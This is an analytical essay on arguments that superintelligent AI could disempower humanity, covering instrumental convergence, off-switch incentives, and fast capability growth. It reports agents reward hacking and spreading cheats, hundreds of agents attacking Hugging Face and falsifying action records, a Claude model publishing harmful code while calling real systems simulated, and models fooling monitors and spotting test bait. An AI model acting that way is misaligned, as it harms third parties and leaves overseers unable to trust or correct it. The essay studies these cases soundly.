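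In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point about scruples. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs a third and much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would pose little danger. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least a little weight to the welfare of foreigners.

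Defenders of the thesis sometimes reply that a superintelligence would face few drawbacks in acquiring resources. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires. He is right that such drawbacks depend on the goal, but the chance of failure should fall as ability rises, whatever the machine wants. So a superintelligence would probably find more power grabs worth attempting than a person with the same goal would.

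A better objection is that the machine might have scruples. Omohundro's robot has none because he gave it only one goal, and he recommended adding goals that serve other people. But a little concern for people may not be enough, because if a machine can achieve enormous amounts of something else it values, the total may outweigh any fixed penalty for harming us. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping". He accepts that it would be dangerous but argues that nobody has given good reason to expect it.

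### What if the goals really were random?

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and works out which choices it would be likely to make. Of any two options in a single decision, neither is more likely to be the better one. With three or more, the machine is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, because an uncertain option averages over many good and bad outcomes and so is less often the best. In an example with three options, the probabilities of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

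He finds two more biases when decisions come in sequence. One favours choices that leave more choices for later, for much the same reason that the four-outcome example favours staying on. The other favours keeping one's desires. Suppose a machine can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. There are three possible results: *a* with the old desires, *b* with the old desires, and *a* with the new ones. If their values are independent draws from the same distribution, the best result is one that keeps the old desires two times in three.

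Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cleverness, technology or resources. A preference for having more choices later can even work against survival. In one example, a machine can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More of its possible plans begin by pulling the trigger, so a machine with random desires will probably do that. He also points out that an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

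When Gallow posted a draft online, commenters objected to his comparing options two at a time. Suppose 900 of 1,000 possible plans begin with improving technology. Even if each plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one, the best of all 1,000 will begin with improving technology about 90% of the time. Gallow agreed that the number of plans creates a bias in favour of such beginnings. But those plans may also leave more to chance, which creates a bias against them, and he didn't know which bias would be larger. He asked anyone who disliked his way of drawing desires at random to suggest a better one.

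Thorstad objects to counting outcomes this way. In a thought experiment he calls the Dreamland Problem, he replaces the single shutdown outcome with a large network of states that the machine can move between but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If 100 Dreamland outcomes replace A in the small example, the best outcome is in Dreamland with probability 100/103, or about 97%. By the same reasoning that made shutdown unattractive, most machines would then choose Dreamland.

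Anyone who accepts this result must also accept that makers could remove the danger by telling their machines about Dreamland. Another response is that a sensible machine would see that all the sheep-counting states are nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad sympathises with this second response, but accepting it means giving up the idea that we can predict behaviour by counting states. Defenders can reply that the outcomes of staying on differ in ways that matter to many goals, as a world full of chessboards differs from a world full of factories. That seems right, but it relies on a judgement about which differences machines will care about, and the theorems don't provide one.

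### Trained goals are not random draws

Nobody picks an AI system's goal at random. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Someone could have the reverse values, but it isn't just luck that he doesn't. If he could also blackmail or murder her, there would be many more ways to rearrange his values that would make him a criminal, but he wouldn't be much more likely to become one.

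Turner and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They noted that some rearrangements of a goal may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. But they thought it might be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Later theorems come closer to real systems. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many decision-makers that don't act optimally. The following year Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only goals consistent with the rewards a system received in training. If a system never had a chance to resist shutdown during training, many different goals would have produced the same behaviour there, but those goals may lead to different actions when the chance arises. Under simplifying assumptions, Krakovna and Kramár proved that such a system would probably avoid shutdown. In an online discussion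 of this work, Jannes Elstner argued that it bears more directly on particular trained agents than Turner's theorems do, since those describe a whole collection of possible agents.

Their result depends on an assumption about how the remaining goals apply to new situations. If training also teaches a system to accept correction, and it continues to do so in new situations, few of the remaining goals may favour resistance. The theorems give good reason to worry about the parts of a machine's goal that training leaves open, but no way to measure how large those parts are.

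### Which goals does the argument cover?

The argument applies most fully to goals that have no upper limit and extend far into the future, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A machine with such a goal can always use more resources, and it has plenty of time to make acquiring them worthwhile.

Impatience doesn't remove the incentive to seek power. An agent that cares less about rewards the further off they are also cares less about what it will have to give up then, so Bostrom concluded that it might never reach a point where sending out another probe stops being worthwhile. A firm deadline does limit the incentive, because a machine that cares about nothing after five o'clock has no use for a factory that opens at six.

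Limited goals give a machine less reason to seek power. A machine that has to make exactly 100 paperclips will recount them forever only if it has nothing better to do and checking doesn't lower its score. If success is worth 1 point, going from 99.99% to 99.9999% certainty gains it 0.000099 points, so a machine that loses 0.001 points for each check will stop.

Even a short, limited task can give a machine a reason to resist interference. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot that is sent only to fetch coffee but has an incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. Disabling the switch makes sense if doing so is easy and someone might press it, but extermination makes much less sense because it would take longer than fetching the coffee and be more likely to fail.

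The argument is weakest for deferential goals, which make what the machine should do depend partly on what people decide. *Stopping Superintelligence*, an essay on the website alife.co.uk, argues that careful goal design could produce a machine that doesn't mind being turned off. The design would also have to cover anything the machine builds. Omohundro warned in his 2008 talk that a machine with a built-in revulsion against changing its own code might build another machine to do the work.

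A machine may also defer to people because it is unsure what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this idea in 2017 as the "off-switch game". Suppose a machine's only goal is to benefit its user, and it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the user knows whether the plan is good and will switch the machine off when it is bad, letting her keep the off switch is worth 6 on average.

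That advantage shrinks as the machine grows more confident. If it is 99.9% sure the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.98 and leaving her a perfect veto is worth 9.99. If she mistakenly vetoes one good plan in a hundred, leaving her the veto is worth only 9.89, so the machine does better by disabling the switch. It would make the same calculation if its confidence were misplaced.

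## Do AI systems trained today end up with the wrong goals?

To some extent they do. Current models sometimes cheat to get a passing score, and in 2026 several broke into real companies' computers while working on narrow tasks. Nobody has found a model with a lasting goal of ruling or killing people. How reassuring that is depends on where a model's goals come from. Nobody writes a goal into a language model, whereas Omohundro could stipulate that his robot cared about chess.

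### How a model gets its dispositions

A language model uses billions of numbers to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training adjusts these numbers in many small steps, each meant to improve the model's results. Companies usually train models in three stages.

The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. To do this well, it has to continue a physics paper as a physicist would and a villain's speech as a villain would, so it learns to imitate many kinds of character.

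The company then teaches the model to play one character, a helpful assistant. People write sample answers and compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second program learns to predict which answer they would prefer. That program's predictions become the model's score. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this stage can reward flattery as well as helpfulness.

The last stage of training is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The model tries each task many times, and training makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely, whether or not anyone knows how it succeeded.

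Training can go wrong because the score used to reward a model's answers is flawed. OpenAI's GPT-5 models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026), the company traced the habit to a score meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favour answers with creature metaphors. The habit then spread into other training data.

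Goblins are harmless, but the same process can teach reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Suppose 5 of every 100 training tasks are impossible as written, but a model can fool the program that checks them. On those tasks, an honest attempt always scores 0 and a successful cheat scores 1, so training will encourage cheating on them even if the instructions forbid it.

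A model can also learn the wrong goal when its score is well specified. If a programmer trains a video game character to fetch a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same score. She can't tell from the score which goal the character has learned until somebody moves the coin.

### The argument from evolution

In "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we should normally expect this kind of mismatch. Training selects for behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same good behaviour while a model is weak and closely watched. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains their view, nobody can predict a person's behaviour from their genome, and engineers know even less about how a model's numbers produce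 its behaviour.

Their main example is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors on one measure, roughly how many copies of their genes they left behind. It produced people who like sweet food and sex, which helped them spread their genes at the time, rather than people who want to leave as many copies as possible. Later, people invented sucralose and contraceptives, which let them enjoy sweetness with almost no calories and sex without pregnancy. An observer watching early humans eat ripe fruit would have had trouble telling whether they liked sugar or cared about nutrition.

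Soares gave the same analogy when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked why today's mostly helpful chatbots shouldn't give us hope. On this view, a chatbot may be like those early humans, behaving well because its circumstances still resemble its training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals.

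Sucralose is a strange example to use as evidence that training produces the wrong goals. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that our taste for sugar became a problem for health and fertility once food was plentiful, so a sweetener without calories brings us closer to what evolution selected for. Eating sucralose doesn't stop people from having children. Contraception is a better example because it lets people enjoy sex without producing the offspring that selection favoured.

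Other critics say that evolution is a poor model of training. The philosopher Will MacAskill accepts that the analogy shows a system may behave unexpectedly in new circumstances, but he doesn't accept it as a guide to how hard the problem is. Unlike evolution, developers are deliberately trying to make a system that keeps its goals in a new environment. They can also test a model in thousands of artificial situations, correct it during training and examine its internal activity.

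*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that AI companies shouldn't expect a sudden break, like the one in human evolution, between the process that shapes a learner and what the learner goes on to do. Evolution acted on genes, and each brain then did vastly more learning of its own, most of which was lost when the person died. Human abilities took off once people could pass on a substantial part of what they had learned. AI companies, by contrast, train one large model directly.

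Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, has suggested selective breeding as another comparison. If careful people bred animals for friendliness, and kept checking and correcting as the animals became smarter, the method might keep working even after the animals were much smarter than humans.

I doubt that any of these analogies can settle how often training goes wrong.

Evolution and the coin game both show that selection can produce aims that differ from what was selected for, but neither shows how often this happens. A review in Lawfare lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. The critics' optimism, on the other hand, depends on developers noticing when they reward the wrong thing, and in 2026 developers sometimes failed to notice.

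### How one bad lesson spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave models that already behaved well further training on one narrow task, answering requests for code with code that contained security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models then gave toxic answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

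The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The models that showed the effect seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would put a security hole in someone's program without mentioning it.

Betley's team chose the bad examples deliberately. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in models that learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training. Those models went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute followed this up in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found some of the same effect outside a company's production training.

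MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with being a bad AI, so a model that learns to cheat also takes on a bad AI's other traits. They could break this link by adding one line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) objects that a fix that depends on the wording of a prompt doesn't solve the problem. At the least, the fix requires developers to know where a model might cheat.

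If the explanation is right, these models acquired a recognisable human idea of a villain rather than the alien aims that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. A familiar kind of villain is easier to detect than alien aims, and good examples in the training text may encourage a good character in the same way.

### Cheating in teams

Companies increasingly run models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, often in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four fifths of which ran on one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

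| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |

Much of this cheating seems to happen because agents assume that whatever the system accepts is allowed. Among agents with no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A teammate's cheat also showed other agents a method that worked. Warnings helped, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after an honest agent gave one warning, and 2 after a second warning.

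The habit of cheating wasn't very durable. When agents got a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had encountered an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated.

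Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which models cheat more may depend on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his own experiments, so they show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts.

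A less artificial case involved 100 Google DeepMind agents that were proving mathematical theorems. One of them found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the group then "solved" all 34 remaining problems with fake proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the cheats spread through the agents' shared library. tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents, more than the share that cheated, warned others, checked the fakes or filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

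### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string of characters. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

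The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret string for any exercise, but they expected the scorer to fail them for getting it the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check in place, so they could have handed in the answers.

METR used an AI model to classify the reasons 100 agents had for joining during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 had a wider interest in shared computers and login details. This is a small-scale example of Bostrom's instrumental convergence, since nobody had asked the agents to collect access to other people's machines.

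There was much less evidence of self-preservation. Some agents agreed to end their own runs, or ruin their own chance of passing, so that other agents could learn something. This is consistent with Omohundro's argument if the sacrifice serves the agent's own goal. But these agents were often helping unfamiliar agents with different exercises, which an agent interested only in its own score would have no reason to do. "Score-seeking" therefore describes most of the agents' behavior, but not this kind of help.

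The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered the plan manipulative. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The agents' reasoning about the falsification concerned the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people.

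The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators couldn't question the unreleased model behind most of the activity, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to read the transcripts. They had no mandate to ask how the behaviour arose in training. Willison (2026) suspects this is the key question, because the trouble first appeared while OpenAI was training a new model in May. OpenAI's own report calls reward hacking a common problem and adds that persistence, though valuable, can amplify misalignment.

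The 700 attackers weren't a fair sample of OpenAI's agents either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The company later found a fourth case. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September, after a longer inquiry, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly.

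The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that check new software. The model then used login details from one of those machines to enter a company's live database.

Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 mostly described its surroundings as a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The original model had clearly recognised such evidence at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

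The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention the possibility, but hardly changed what it did. An unmistakable statement that they were real stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Mythos 5 wasn't trying to hurt anyone, but it gave too little weight to the chance that it would. A far more capable model that was this reckless could do great damage.

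The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted. It took some action against the company in about 69% of replays. That rate fell to 23% when a notice forbade access and to zero after a direct instruction. An unreleased research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it usually carried on in replays. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own practice target and tried eight times to give up, but the command for giving up didn't work.

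In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This is good evidence against a hidden plan, but the models may not always have been candid. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when they told it that the operators wouldn't read its reply.

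### Can better training fix this?

Anthropic found no single cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5, but it regrets its choice of which version to release. It had trained one version with exercises that reward accepting failure when a task is truly impossible, and another without them. Employees found the second version more usable, and the company released it after tests showed that it behaved only slightly worse. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider range of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

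Newer models did better in a simulated exercise that an automated tester designed to tempt them. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models' rates are still high, but they took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was fake.

Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight ordinary models carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This is some of the best evidence that flawed scores can cause serious misbehaviour, and that developers can prevent some of it by fixing the scores.

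Researchers are also getting better at reading a model's internal activity, which lets them check what the model writes about itself. Anthropic has a tool that translates this activity into plain English. On Mythos 5, it gave weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The tool can produce false details, so the researchers gave its output more weight when a second method supported it. Vaid found that when a small open model saw a cheat accepted, its internal activity partly resembled its activity when the instructions allowed cheating.

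Neither method can yet certify that a model has good goals. Ordinary monitoring also has gaps. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when that reasoning was removed.

### What good behaviour can tell us

Current models usually follow instructions and express humane values when people ask them about right and wrong. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. If training produced aims as unrelated to the intended ones as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, one might expect to see more signs of them by now.

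They answer that a clever model with the wrong goals would also behave well while people could still correct it. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists, among other critiques, an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The complaint has some force, because if safe and dangerous models would both behave well today, their good behaviour isn't evidence for the theory. It doesn't prove the models safe either.

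The incidents provide some evidence about the models' goals because they show what the models did when they could have gone further. The agents at Hugging Face had hundreds of collaborators and access to other people's systems, and they spent most of their effort on passing an exam. Mythos 5 reached the open internet and kept working on its exercise. If those models had a hidden goal of taking control, these would have been good opportunities to act on it, although a cautious model might have waited for a better one.

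Passing an exam is also a limited goal with a deadline, so it gives an agent little reason to seek lasting power. Companies now want agents that run for months and manage other agents. Such an agent would have more time to benefit from extra resources and more reason to influence who controls its score.

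## Why would the first superintelligence matter more than later ones?

When AI models cheated or broke into other companies' systems in 2026, their developers could read the records afterwards and train the next version differently. In the extinction argument, the first superintelligence matters more than later ones because it might end this kind of correction. It might stop people from changing it and decide which machines come after it.

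The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason for expecting such a machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vinge 1993).

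Good also thought that someone would probably build a superintelligent machine before 2000, and that human survival depended on building it early. According to the writer James Barrat, by 1998 Good suspected that "extinction" would be a better word than "survival". Alan Turing had been gloomier from the start, saying in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

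I. J. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. If he was right, people will directly choose the goals of only the first. Yudkowsky argues that a machine has a reason to keep its goals, so the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may determine the future of all intelligence that comes from Earth. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) compares that mind to the first molecule that could copy itself, which was crude but mattered because it came first.

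### How fast could ability grow?

A simple equation shows what the argument needs. Let *I* be a machine's ability, starting at 1, and suppose it grows at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *I*ᵃ. The exponent *a* describes how much existing ability helps to produce more. With time in years, the equation gives these results:

| *a* | Time to double | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Time to grow a millionfold | Type of growth |
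|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 61 | 1,998 | slower than exponential |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 10 | 30 | slower than exponential |
| 1 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 13.8 | exponential |
| 1.1 | 0.67 | 5.0 | 7.5 | infinite after 10 years |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | infinite after 1 year |

Whenever *a* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and ability reaches infinity after 1/(*a* − 1) years. The first doubling takes between six and ten months in every row, so someone who watched only that doubling would learn little about later growth.

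Yudkowsky described the case *a* = 2, over a longer time scale, in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). In his example, human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and then AI systems running on those computers take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would take place in that time. Yudkowsky now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete.

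The series breaks down because thinking is only part of the work. The twenty-first doubling would take one minute, and nobody can manufacture and install a new chip in a minute. If each doubling also needs three months of manufacturing that faster thinking can't shorten, the first ten doublings take about six and a half years instead of four. After that, speed doubles roughly every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth. Physical limits eventually end that growth too. Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

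The argument doesn't depend on the infinity, which isn't real. A machine that doubled its speed every three months would be 16 times as fast after a year.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a more general version, in which ability grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of making improvements. In his main example, human effort stays constant, the machine adds effort in proportion to its ability, and improvements become easier as that ability rises. The machine's ability doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

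### From a head start to control of the world

Suppose two companies are six months apart. If ability doubles every two years, the leader is always about 19% ahead, and its rival can still compete. In Yudkowsky's series, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before, by the time the leader's machine is 1,024 times as fast as it was at the start, the follower's is only about 8 times as fast.

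Bostrom calls a lead big enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Whoever has one could form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A democratic world government would count as a singleton, so a singleton need not be cruel. But a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a strong reason to form one, because a second superintelligence with different goals would be its most dangerous possible competitor. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs.

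Bostrom expected AI to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in anywhere from minutes to a few years, and thought a single project would then probably gain a decisive advantage. He accepted that a slower transition would give rivals more time to compete and everyone else more time to react.

### Why there might be no second try

Engineers usually learn from failures how to make things safe. Air travel is safe partly because investigators have studied so many crashes. With a superintelligence, the failure that matters most is a successful takeover, after which nobody would be able to use the lesson. This is what people mean when they say humanity gets only one try. Developers can still run as many experiments as they like on weaker systems.

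But developers may not learn from those experiments whether a machine would seize control if it could, because they can safely test only machines too weak to do so. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful. A test can also mislead without any deceit, since a weak machine may leave the power grid alone only because it has never had a way to affect it.

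Developers could fake the opportunity by showing a weaker model what looks like a way to take control, but this becomes harder as models get better at spotting fakes. METR's *Notes* (2026) describes work by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because they noticed that the surroundings looked fake or that a task was bait.

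The one-try argument is more convincing if capability grows in large steps between systems. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, the first one that would attempt a takeover may be barely able to succeed, and could easily fail in plain view. It might also misjudge its chances, or act early because it expects its makers to replace it. A failed attempt would give people a warning and another try, but they probably won't get either if capability grows a thousandfold between one serious test and the next.

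### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any project could pull so far ahead. He argued about it with Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects. ("Foom" is their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's ability.)

Hanson asked readers to imagine being asked to invest in a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve the tools again, and keep the results to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince them that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why they should find a small team of AI minds improving itself any more believable.

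The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying it. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right idea early and a skilled team, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

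Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Better software helped the team work but didn't change their brains, while an AI could improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements. Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI to the arrival of human brains, which did lead to one species taking over.

They agreed on much of what lets one competitor dominate. A leader gains more if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if past wins make future ones easier, or if it can easily grab something valuable and defend it. It gains less if rivals can copy its work or if it depends on them for supplies. They disagreed mainly about which of these conditions would hold for AI.

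Some evidence from language models favours Hanson. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Improving data means collecting and filtering huge amounts of text, which looks more like thousands of small insights than one big rewrite. But AI systems can do that work too, and a company can keep the results secret.

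### Harder ideas, slow experiments and scarce chips

Thorstad mainly objects that nobody has shown that fast growth would last. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and calculated that it would become infinite in November 2026. The date has passed, and the United Nations expects the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The philosopher David Chalmers defended runaway growth by pointing out how much more Turing could design than an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries.

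Ideas generally get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold. Bostrom, by contrast, assumes in his example that improvements get easier.

The figure for chips weakens the case for an intelligence explosion less than it seems to. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. If machines did all the research, and each doubling raised their research output by more than 14%, the doublings would still come faster and faster.

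Thorstad also cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and several other tasks. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds one unit to research output. Going from one unit to two is a gain of 100%, but going from seven to eight is only 14%, and after that the doublings would slow down. But twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a machine researcher, so output could keep pace with the chips as long as the extra copies had something useful to do.

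AIs that do AI research may spend much of their time waiting for experiments. If a machine does nine tenths of a job almost instantly but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. Experiments are a likely bottleneck because researchers often have to try a new training method on many chips before they know whether it works. Making more chips requires mines, factories and power stations. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested in 2010 that there might be a glut of hardware by the time someone wrote the right software. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought in spring 2026 that the price of computing power might be rising, which would suggest a shortage.

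Thorstad's argument makes it hard to believe that a machine could go from human-level ability to vastly superhuman power within days. It is much weaker against the possibility that AI research speeds up tenfold for a few years, which might be enough to create a large lead. Thorstad accepts that some arguments for catastrophe don't require an intelligence explosion, but he says their defenders must also show that a less extraordinary machine could defeat humanity, when even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fail.

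### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Good's feedback loop has started, although people are still part of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which an AI is given a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce the results. In 2024 AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time, and fifteen months later the test was too easy to be useful. Anthropic also compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

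In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This suggests that AI can take over the work of improving AI, which supports the first premise of the extinction argument, that someone will build a machine far beyond human ability.

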